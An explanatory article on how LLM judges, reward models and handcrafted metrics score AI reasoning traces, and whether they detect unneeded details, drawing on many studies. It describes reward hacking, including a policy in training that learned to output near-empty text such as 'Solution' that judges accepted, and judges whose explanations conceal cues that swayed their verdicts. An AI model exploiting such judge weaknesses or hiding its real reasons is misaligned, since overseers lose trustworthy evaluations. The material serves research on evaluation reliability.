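# Scoring the quality of AI reasoning with LLM judges and handcrafted metrics, and whether the scores detect unneeded information

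## Reasoning traces, scorers and training rewards

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace is often explicitly marked. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had their model put the trace inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so that a program can separate the two.

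The trace helps the model as well as human readers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains that a standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it struggles with searches whose length depends on the problem. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model can record a partial result and continue from it.

Take a shop that uses a model to decide on refunds. The model receives the order record, the customer's message and the shop's refund policy. It writes this trace and then answers "refuse":

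1. The order is dated 1 March.
2. The refund request came on 15 April.
3. That is 45 days.
4. The limit is 30 days.
5. The customer mentioned a divorce.
6. 45 exceeds 30, so refuse.

Each line is a step, which is a sentence or short unit that some methods score separately. The decision is correct. The divorce is a true detail from the customer's message, and the decision would have been the same without it.

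### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer, an outcome check, compares the final answer with a known correct one or, for code, runs the program against test cases. In the refund case, it would check only the refusal and none of the six steps.

An LLM judge is a language model that follows instructions to grade another model's output or choose between two outputs, sometimes with a reference answer. It can read the whole trace and apply almost any criterion that its instructions describe. But Nwadike and colleagues recommend using LLM judges only where no mechanical check exists, and consider their grades weaker evidence than a verified calculation or a checked proof.

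A process reward model scores each step, usually for correctness, so it would return six numbers for the refund trace. Their meaning depends on the training labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. Human annotators can mark correctness. Developers commonly estimate the chance of success by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often the final answer is correct. Neither label singles out step 5, because the step is correct and a model that continues from it will refuse the refund about as often as one that continues from step 4. Some methods instead score the change in the success rate, which would give step 5 a score of roughly zero. But on a problem this easy, step 4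 might also score low, since the model that continues can still read the policy.

A handcrafted metric is a formula that people designed, such as the number of tokens, a count of certain words or the similarity between neighbouring sentences. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes one used as a training reward, the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. The developers added it because the model mixed languages, and they accepted slightly worse performance to make the traces more readable. Such metrics take little compute and give the same result every time. The refund trace would get full marks on the language metric whether or not it mentioned the divorce.

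The categories overlap in practice. A judge that grades reasoning step by step functions as a process reward model, and Liu and colleagues classify it as one.

### What developers do with the scores

One use of reasoning scores is to compare models. Most comparisons still rely on the accuracy of final answers (Tang, Cao and colleagues, *Ring-Zero*, 2026), but accuracy can hide large differences in reasoning quality. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), Pathak, Chen and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from each of nine models, kept the 10% in which the model was most confident, and had an LLM judge grade a sample of those from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two models that both solved 63.6% of a set of mathematics problems differed by 16.5 points when the grades were converted to a 100-point scale. The judge's grades correlated at 0.73 with those of human annotators, so part of this gap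 may come from the judge.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, scored 21 models as agents carrying out long tasks with software tools. Their judge grades every turn on whether it serves the goal, avoids wasted effort, uses the information found and verifies results. They required an adequate process score as well as a good result, which removed what they call lucky passes, 21.2% by their count. That figure can be no more reliable than the judge, because a pass counts as lucky when the judge gives its process a low grade.

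Developers also use scores to select training data. Tang and colleagues, working with a trillion-parameter model, sampled several traces for each question and kept the shortest one that reached the correct answer. They then had the model delete any segments it identified as redundant, and trained a fresh copy of the original base model on the rest. This selection combined an outcome check, a handcrafted metric (length) and an LLM judge. Wu and colleagues ranked about 20,000 agent traces by process score and trained models of three sizes on the best. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts was 10 to 19 percentage points higher than after training on a random selection. That comparison alone does not separate the effect of the process score from that of keeping successful traces.

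The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model in training, or policy, produces many outputs, a reward function gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. A flaw in the score does more damage here than in a ranking of models, because training reinforces outputs that exploit it. This is called reward hacking, where the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. For that reason, *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Ten months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used one for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. It trained an LLM verifier to grade whole proofs, used the grades as a training signal, and added a check on the verifier because it sometimes reported errors that did not exist.

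### Validity, sufficiency and necessity

A step is valid if it is true and follows from the question and any earlier steps. All six steps of the refund trace are valid, including the one about the divorce.

A trace is sufficient if a given reader can recover the answer from it without seeing the question. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tests this with a second model, after deleting the answer from the trace so that the second model cannot copy it. If "so refuse" is deleted from step 6, the refund trace is still sufficient for anyone who knows what a refund limit is, since it shows that 45 days have passed and the limit is 30. If step 4 is also removed, every remaining step is still valid, because the policy that came with the question sets a limit of 30 days. But the trace is no longer sufficient, because someone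 who has only the trace learns that 45 exceeds 30 but not what the 30 stands for. They might guess that it is the refund limit, but the trace no longer contains that fact.

Conversely, if the model had miscounted and written 54 days in step 3, then carried the mistake into step 6, the trace would contain an invalid step but would still lead any reader to refuse.

A step is necessary if removing it would stop a given reader from reaching the answer. Step 5 is unnecessary for anyone applying the shop's policy. A reader who can count days does not need step 3, and a reader who trusts step 3 does not need the dates, but if all three are removed, nothing explains the 45 in step 6. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises this problem for tests that remove a step and check whether the answer changes, because when a trace contains several routes to the answer, its steps can look decorative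 even though the model used them. Step 4 is necessary for a customer who sees only the trace, but not for a clerk who has the refund policy at hand.

Information in a trace is unneeded if a given reader could reach the same decision without it, whether or not it is true. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) object that evaluation has focused on whether a step is true and largely overlooked whether it is needed. They also concede that people's judgments of necessity are often subjective, which is one reason the question has had less attention. Some judges are instructed to consider necessity. The grading prompt in *REFACT* (2026) describes the ideal chain as "MINIMAL AND SUFFICIENT" and tells the judge to give no credit for irrelevant facts, even when the source material supports them.

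None of these properties establishes that the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model arrived at its answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong.

### The usual criteria

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that researchers were scoring traces on inconsistent criteria, and sorted the criteria into four groups: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step is factual if its facts have a reliable source, either the question or general knowledge. Step 2 of the refund trace would fail on factuality if it gave a date that isn't in the customer's message. A step is valid, in their narrower sense, if it has no logical errors, so the miscount of 54 days would violate validity. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it depends on. Without step 4, step 6 would still be valid, but it would be incoherent because no earlier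 step supplies the 30.

Judging coherence involves deciding what a reader can take for granted, and annotators disagree about that. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which is labeled necessary to an explanation in one dataset and unnecessary in another.

Utility means that a step contributes to reaching the correct final answer. Of the four criteria, step 5 fails only this one, so utility is the natural criterion for detecting unneeded information. But a step can have utility without being necessary. Step 3 has utility because it makes progress towards the answer, even for a reader who could have counted the days without it. Researchers also often measure utility as the expected chance of success from a given step onwards, which a harmless aside doesn't change.

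Developers first used utility as a substitute for validity because counting right answers costs less than paying annotators to check steps. Lee and Hockenmaier report that it is better to treat the two as complementary. They diverge mainly because some logically wrong steps still lead to the correct answer. A process reward model trained to approve only steps that were both valid and useful beat models trained on either property alone. Step 5 shows the opposite mismatch, since it is valid but not useful.

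### What an outcome reward leaves out

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

which equals 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The trace does not appear in the formula. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same thing token by token: the reward is zero at every token until the last, where a single number arrives for the whole output. The full refund trace earns 1. So does the version without the limit, and so does the version with the miscount. If training then credits every token of a successful output equally, it makes the mention of the divorce more likely along with the mention of the limit.

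Outcome rewards can also reinforce flawed reasoning. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) warns that this happens when a trace reaches the right answer by coincidence, particularly where the answer is a simple value that a model can guess. A refund decision is very easy to guess because it has only two possible answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for such traces among outputs with correct final answers. The judge gave lower grades on problems that the model had rarely solved at the start. On problems that the model failed to learn, the grades did not improve with training. In other experiments, outcome rewards made traces less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks, by Yu and colleagues' measure.

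Guo and colleagues did not reward the reasoning trace itself, because they hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover. They trained their model with a reward for correct answers and a small formatting requirement, and its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a model to get answers right, but they do not ensure that people can read the trace or rely on it.

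The obvious remedy is to reward the steps. For a trace with $T$ steps, the textbook's process reward adds up the scores of the steps:

$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ given the question and the steps so far. This shows where a trace went wrong, but it brings a difficulty of its own. If every valid step earns a positive score, a sum grows with each valid step, and adding the divorce raises the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cautions accordingly that step-level feedback can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless some constraint on the whole trace accompanies it.

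### The cost of unneeded information

Every token takes computation, and unneeded reasoning can waste a lot of it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a trace in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved an easy algebra problem in the first of 86 steps. It spent the other 85 deriving the same conclusion in different ways and considering which logarithm the question referred to. On a harder problem, the same model wrote 45 steps and none were redundant, so length alone is a poor guide to how much of a trace is unneeded.

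Unneeded steps also make the decisive ones harder to find. A manager who reviews the refund has to pick out the 30-day limit from the details of the customer's circumstances. The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier offers some support from automated evaluators, which were sometimes more accurate when they received only the relevant earlier steps instead of the whole trace, because the distracting material was gone. People may not benefit as much, but they are more likely than a model to stop partway through 86 steps.

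The trace also creates a privacy problem, because the customer told the shop about a divorce, perhaps to explain the delay, and the model copied this into a text that may end up in a log, in front of other staff or in another program's input. The refusal itself doesn't mention the customer's marriage. An outcome check would pass this trace. A scorer that checked whether each step was true would also pass it, because the information about the divorce is true, which is also why disclosing it harms the customer.

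## How an LLM judge scores reasoning, and what its score hides

A developer can ask an LLM judge whether a refund decision required knowing about the customer's divorce, but the judge's answer is usually reduced to a single score. Several design choices determine that score, and each affects how much a reader can learn from it about the reasoning trace.

### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

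$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C),$$

where $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the surrounding prompt, $\oplus$ joins them into one text, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model generates. Anything in the combined text can influence the grade, whether or not the developer meant it to count.

The prompt normally contains a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each grade. Pathak and colleagues had their judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, grade reasoning on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. (In their rubric, faithfulness only means that the reasoning is consistent and stays on topic.) A utility grade of 5, the highest, means "Every step is necessary and correct, efficient path to solution". A 4 allows "minor inefficiencies or small errors". The utility grade therefore covers necessity but combines it with correctness.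 The refund trace could lose the same point for mentioning the divorce or for a small arithmetic error.

The amount of detail in the prompt also affects how lenient a judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to a different judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges' overall accuracy rarely changed, so a strict judge and a lenient one can be about equally accurate while making opposite mistakes.

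The developer must then decide what else the judge sees. Pathak and colleagues supplied the question, the trace with its final answer, and the correct answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how typos and other small changes to a question affect models, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade traces written by Claude Opus 4.5. They removed the final answer from each trace and told the judge to ignore whether the model had been right, but still showed the judge the correct answer. Traces that led to correct answers received higher grades. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that the grades measure something real, since good reasoning should lead to more correct answers. But a judge that knows the answer could also be rewarding any trace that heads towards it.

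Research on exam grading gives some reason to suspect this. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. Without the rubric, scores rose and judges disagreed more. If judges of reasoning rely as heavily on the reference answer, their grades partly repeat the outcome check, and a trace that correctly refuses the refund has an advantage whatever else it contains.

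According to Gu and colleagues, the verdict can be a score, a yes-or-no answer, a choice between two outputs or a selection from a longer list. When there are several criteria, the developer can request all the grades at once or each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests in its main experiments, because a grader's general impression can affect all the grades when they are given together.

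### From verdict to number

The simplest conversion uses the grade the judge writes. Pathak and colleagues subtract 1 from each of the four grades, divide each result by 4 and take the average. If the refund trace received a 4 for utility and 5 for everything else, it would score 93.75 out of 100. A trace whose only 4 was for coherence would get the same score.

Another method uses the probabilities behind the written grade. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including each possible grade. The expected score is the average of the grades weighted by these probabilities:

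$$s = \sum_x x \, p(x),$$

where $x$ runs over the possible grades and $p(x)$ is the probability of grade $x$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a well-known version called G-Eval, in which the judge first writes out the steps of its evaluation. G-Eval then rescales the probabilities of the allowed grades so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that a judge grading the refund trace for utility gives a probability of 0.2 to a grade of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. The expected score is

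$$s = 3(0.2) + 4(0.5) + 5(0.3) = 4.1.$$

Now suppose someone deletes the mention of the divorce and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The expected score rises to 4.3, but the most likely grade is 4 both times. A developer who looked only at the written grade would conclude that the deletion made no difference.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the single most likely grade, using four judges and two collections of paired responses in which people had marked the better response in each pair. The expected score identified the preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because whole-number grades often tie. On one collection, the most likely grades from the small model Llama-3.1-8B were tied for 35% of pairs.

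The method barely changes the score when the judge is nearly certain. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities on a four-point research quality scale are about 99.7% for a 3, 0.3% for a 2 and 0.005% for a 4, so the expected score is 2.997. Some commercial models do not disclose token probabilities. A developer can instead run the judge many times and average the grades, as *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) does with about 100 outputs.

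Averaging also loses information. The judge in the refund example found the trace slightly short of excellent, but a judge that gave a 77.5% probability to a 5 (excellent) and 22.5% to a 1 (useless) would produce the same expected score of 4.1.

Even the choice of scale can change the result. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the range of numbers. It converted all scores to a 100-point scale and compared 12 ranges with a 0–5 scale. The change of range moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Whole grades on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding could explain shifts of up to 10 points but not larger ones. Some of the ranges were odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but an ordinary 0–100 scale also moved 24.2% of scores by more than 10 points on a test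 of following instructions, though only 5% on a set of mathematics problems. Grading the quality of reasoning is probably more like grading how well instructions were followed, because there is no single correct grade to look up.

### Grading one trace or comparing two

The methods so far are pointwise: the judge grades each trace on its own. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two traces and says which is better. Judges can favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. GPT-4o, the strongest of their four judges, agreed with people on 90.5% of one collection when it compared responses and on 88.0% when it scored them separately. The three smaller judges often did better with separate scores.

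Pointwise scores are also noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that on a 0–5 scale, noise can account for differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points between systems, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published results it examined was 0.28 points. It attributes the problem to pointwise scoring rather than to LLM judges themselves.

Pairwise grading also helps detect unneeded information. If a developer gives the judge two copies of the refund trace and only one mentions the divorce, a consistent preference must come from that sentence or the length it adds. A preference between two independently written traces is much harder to interpret because they differ in many ways. But a pairwise verdict only ranks the two traces, so the better one may still be full of unneeded details.

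The judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that this narrowed the judge's distribution over possible grades. In one pointwise test, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grade follows from the one line of argument the judge has written, so the distribution loses much of the information that the expected score uses. Judges that did not reason first were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons that used expected scores.

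Reasoning mostly helped when the judge had to name the better response. One small judge, Prometheus-2-7B, agreed with people 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. All four judges predate the widespread use of models trained to reason at length, so these results may not hold for current judges.

### What the grade does not reveal

If the refund trace receives a 4 for utility, the judge may have taken off a point for the divorce, for a subtraction that any reader could do, or for its style. The grade is the same in each case, so the developer can't tell from it which sentence to remove. An expected score of 4.1 is more precise, but it doesn't identify the cause either.

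Grading each criterion separately should narrow down the reasons for a score, but only if the grades can vary independently. Pathak and colleagues compared four grades across 54 combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlations between faithfulness, coherence and utility ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone produced almost the same order as using all four criteria.

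The utility grade evidently adds only a little to the other criteria. Among models with nearly equal accuracy, the gap in reasoning scores was 7.4 times the gap in accuracy with all four criteria and 6.5 times without utility. The correlations also describe averages over many traces, so they could hide individual traces that failed only on utility. Some of the overlap comes from the rubric, under which the judge should deduct faithfulness points for going off topic and utility points for steps that don't advance the solution, so the divorce could lower the refund trace's grade on both.

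Romanou and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer judge and a different rubric. GPT-5 Thinking graded logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity and justification of the answer from 0 to 100, and gave an overall grade. The correlations between these grades were all at least 0.9, so the researchers kept only the overall grade. None of the criteria directly covers unneeded steps. Completeness measures whether necessary steps are missing, which the divorce does not affect.

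An overall grade can also depart from the criteria that are supposed to justify it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that tries to predict a judge's overall verdicts from its grades on each criterion, allowing for any weighting of the criteria and for interactions between them. The criterion grades explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose verdicts therefore depended almost entirely on something other than the stated criteria. Romanou and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem, since their overall grade correlated at 0.94 or more with every criterion.

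Asking a judge to name the fault in a model's reasoning, instead of grading the reasoning, can also give unreliable results. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) started as a study of why models fail at reasoning problems, in which a judge assigned each failure to one category. But 50.1% of the failures fitted more than one category, and the procedure assigned the first one that matched. Swapping the order of two tests on the same traces changed the most common category for 11 of 12 models, so the order could have changed what a developer decided to fix.

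A score can match human graders' verdicts without measuring the quality they are judging, because it may track something that tends to accompany that quality, such as length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) built scorers that could not detect the quality being judged, and they still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Planted cues and missing explanations

Many judges give a reason for their verdict, and that reason is the obvious place to look for the feature that influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether these explanations mention a planted cue. The researchers took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and labelled each text with an invented date or type of author. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose the better text and briefly explain why, then swapped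 the labels without changing the texts.

GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels reversed, GPT-4o chose the same answers 42% of the time. It also favored answers labeled as coming from an expert over those labeled as coming from an unknown source. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations and justified their choices by the clarity or completeness of the text.

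A larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The size of the shift and the rate of acknowledgment varied widely, as some of the results show:

| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
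| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

A judge's explanation can omit a cue that changed its verdict or mention one that barely affected it. On average across all judges and labels, explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories. In the last row, the judge often mentioned ethnicity although the label barely changed its choices. Gender labels had no consistent effect and never appeared in the explanations.

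A judge might have good reason to use some of these cues. A science answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and expertise is some evidence of accuracy. These reasons are weaker for stories, and even a judge with a good reason to use a cue should mention it in its explanation. The low rates of mentioning the labels may be partly due to the prompt, which listed the choice before the reason. A judge that follows this order chooses before it explains, and one that reasoned first might mention the labels more often.

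These experiments used answers and stories rather than reasoning traces, and the labels were separate from the texts. But developers can test a trace the same way, by adding or removing one feature and checking whether the grade changes. This is better evidence of what affected the grade than the judge's own explanation.

### Whether the qualities really go together

A judge can tell criteria apart and still give them highly correlated scores. Capable models probably write steps that are more consistent, better ordered and more useful than those of weak models, so even an accurate judge's scores on these criteria would rise and fall together.

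Human graders have a related problem, the halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the grade for each of its qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured this effect in 12 LLM judges scoring essays, with the hypotheses and main analyses registered in advance. The method predicts each grade from essay quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, then checks whether the remaining errors are correlated across criteria. If an essay gets higher grades than predicted for both grammar and argument, a shared impression may be responsible.

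When Sunkavalli had the judges grade two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, the judges typically showed less halo than the people. Their median was 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher of the two human raters on either set. The earlier registered comparison had suggested the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.264 for judges and 0.148 for people, but the judges had graded Portuguese essays, while the human grades came from English essays with different criteria.

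He added this second comparison after seeing the first result, and he considers the question unresolved. The comparison weakens the claim that halo is a defect specific to LLM judges. But it gives little reassurance to a developer who needs the utility grade to provide separate information, because a judge with less halo than a person can still fail to distinguish the criteria well. These figures aren't comparable with the correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for reasoning, because those correlations don't account for real differences in quality.

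Planted flaws are a more direct test because they can separate qualities that usually occur together. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of change to a text, each meant to damage one quality, and had people check the effects. The LLM evaluators still confused the criteria. This is evidence against the explanation that the qualities just occur together, but it comes from older models and general writing tasks.

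Part of the problem may be the common practice of asking for all the grades at once, as Pathak and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues both did. When Sunkavalli asked for each criterion in a separate request, the median halo among six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate requests might also make utility grades for reasoning more independent. But with a rubric like Pathak and colleagues', a separate utility grade would still cover the whole trace and combine unneeded steps with calculation errors.

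## How often judges accept bad reasoning

A judge that can't isolate unneeded steps might still reject reasoning that is plainly bad. The simplest test is a response with no reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten such responses, including "Solution", "Thought process:", a single colon and a single blank space. They had noticed that a judge could accept such responses when a model they were training against one began to write little else.

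In these tests, the judge saw a question, the correct answer and the empty response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer. Every yes was a mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of responses deserving rejection that a judge accepts. These are the average rates over the ten responses:

| Judge | Factual and commonsense questions | Open-domain questions | School arithmetic | High-school mathematics | Olympiad-level mathematics | Overall |
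|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Some single responses were accepted much more often than these averages suggest. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of the school arithmetic problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the high-school problems. Larger judges were not safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion, which had low false-positive rates and also judged ordinary responses well.

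Removing the question from the prompt cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted responses on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. With the question included, the judge may have been checking whether the correct answer fitted the question, which it always did, and making little use of the response. On open-domain questions, the same change only cut the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of it. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it as a wrong response. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten test responses were in the added examples. But a judge trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone already averaged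 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training as a judge, and the truncated solutions mainly removed the remaining bad cases.

### What agreement leaves out

A judge that rejects everything would also pass this test, so Zhao and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common. If 80% of a shop's refund traces are sound, a judge that approves every trace agrees with a careful human 80% of the time.

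Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that approves everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.8$, so its kappa is 0.

The retrained judge and GPT-4o both had a kappa of 0.90 with the human verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.88, even though it had accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't reveal this weakness on a test set of ordinary responses, which are rarely empty.

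Human labels can also be a poor standard. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish between scores that are consistent and scores that reflect the intended quality. They argue that a judge's agreement with people shows that its scores reflect that quality only if the people were measuring it too. They compared three papers that tested LLM judges on the same summarization benchmark. One gave the judge the benchmark's definition of fluency, another used its own, and the third gave none. Labels for whether a reasoning step is needed probably have the same problem, since people often disagree about which steps are needed.

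### Judging an answer with its reasoning attached

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that judges respond to style. The judges read two solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. Simple classifiers that used only word frequencies, or sequences of parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts. This doesn't prove that the judges ignored the reasoning. A classifier gets some verdicts right by guessing the most common one, and style is also a clue to correctness because better models write differently and make fewer mistakes. More worryingly, the judges were often right less than 20% of the time on problems that the weaker of two models had solved and the stronger had not.

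Newer judges vary much more. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether an answer was correct, first with the answer alone and then with the trace that led to it. The judges had no reference answer and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. On 500 factual questions, they accepted these shares of the wrong answers:

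| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B, no trace | Answers by Qwen3-8B, with trace | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, no trace | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the traces, the weak judge was much more easily misled, while two of the three strong judges used the traces to find errors. The strong judges lost this advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. A judge that handles a weak model's traces well may therefore do badly on a stronger model's traces.

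Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more of Qwen3-8B's right answers when it saw the trace, 44% compared with 9% without it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but Qwen3-8B was wrong so often that a judge rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%. Claude's kappa rose only from 0.48 to 0.52, while Qwen3-8B's kappa as a judge fell from 0.23 to 0.05.

On school arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning traces. This doesn't show better judgment, because it approved 99% of the answers and 94% were right. On a set of harder mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding the trace raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 34% to 87% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 1% to 9% for GPT-4o. Strong judges can evidently reject wrong answers despite a misleading trace when they can check the mathematics.

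Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. Of the answers, 44.8% were right. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original traces, 39.2% when the irrelevant statements came last, and 18.4% when they came first. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected nearly every right answer. The irrelevant statements clearly affected the judges, but by making them reject more answers as wrong. A remark about the Earth's orbit is also much easier to spot as irrelevant than the divorce in the refund trace, which at least concerns the customer.

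Tu and colleagues conclude that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. Checking a trace should be harder than checking the answer, because it involves verifying several intermediate steps and the connections between them. This argument is persuasive when the steps depend on facts the judge doesn't know, but less so when an error is visible within a step. For example, a judge that has never seen the shop's refund policy can still work out that 1 March to 15 April is not 54 days. It couldn't tell whether the divorce mattered, though, because the policy might make an exception for family circumstances.

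### Plausible explanations

Even a judge that can answer the question itself can still be misled by an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images and text. They showed each judge an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 29.7% of those with a short justification and 28.6% of those with a reasoning trace. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

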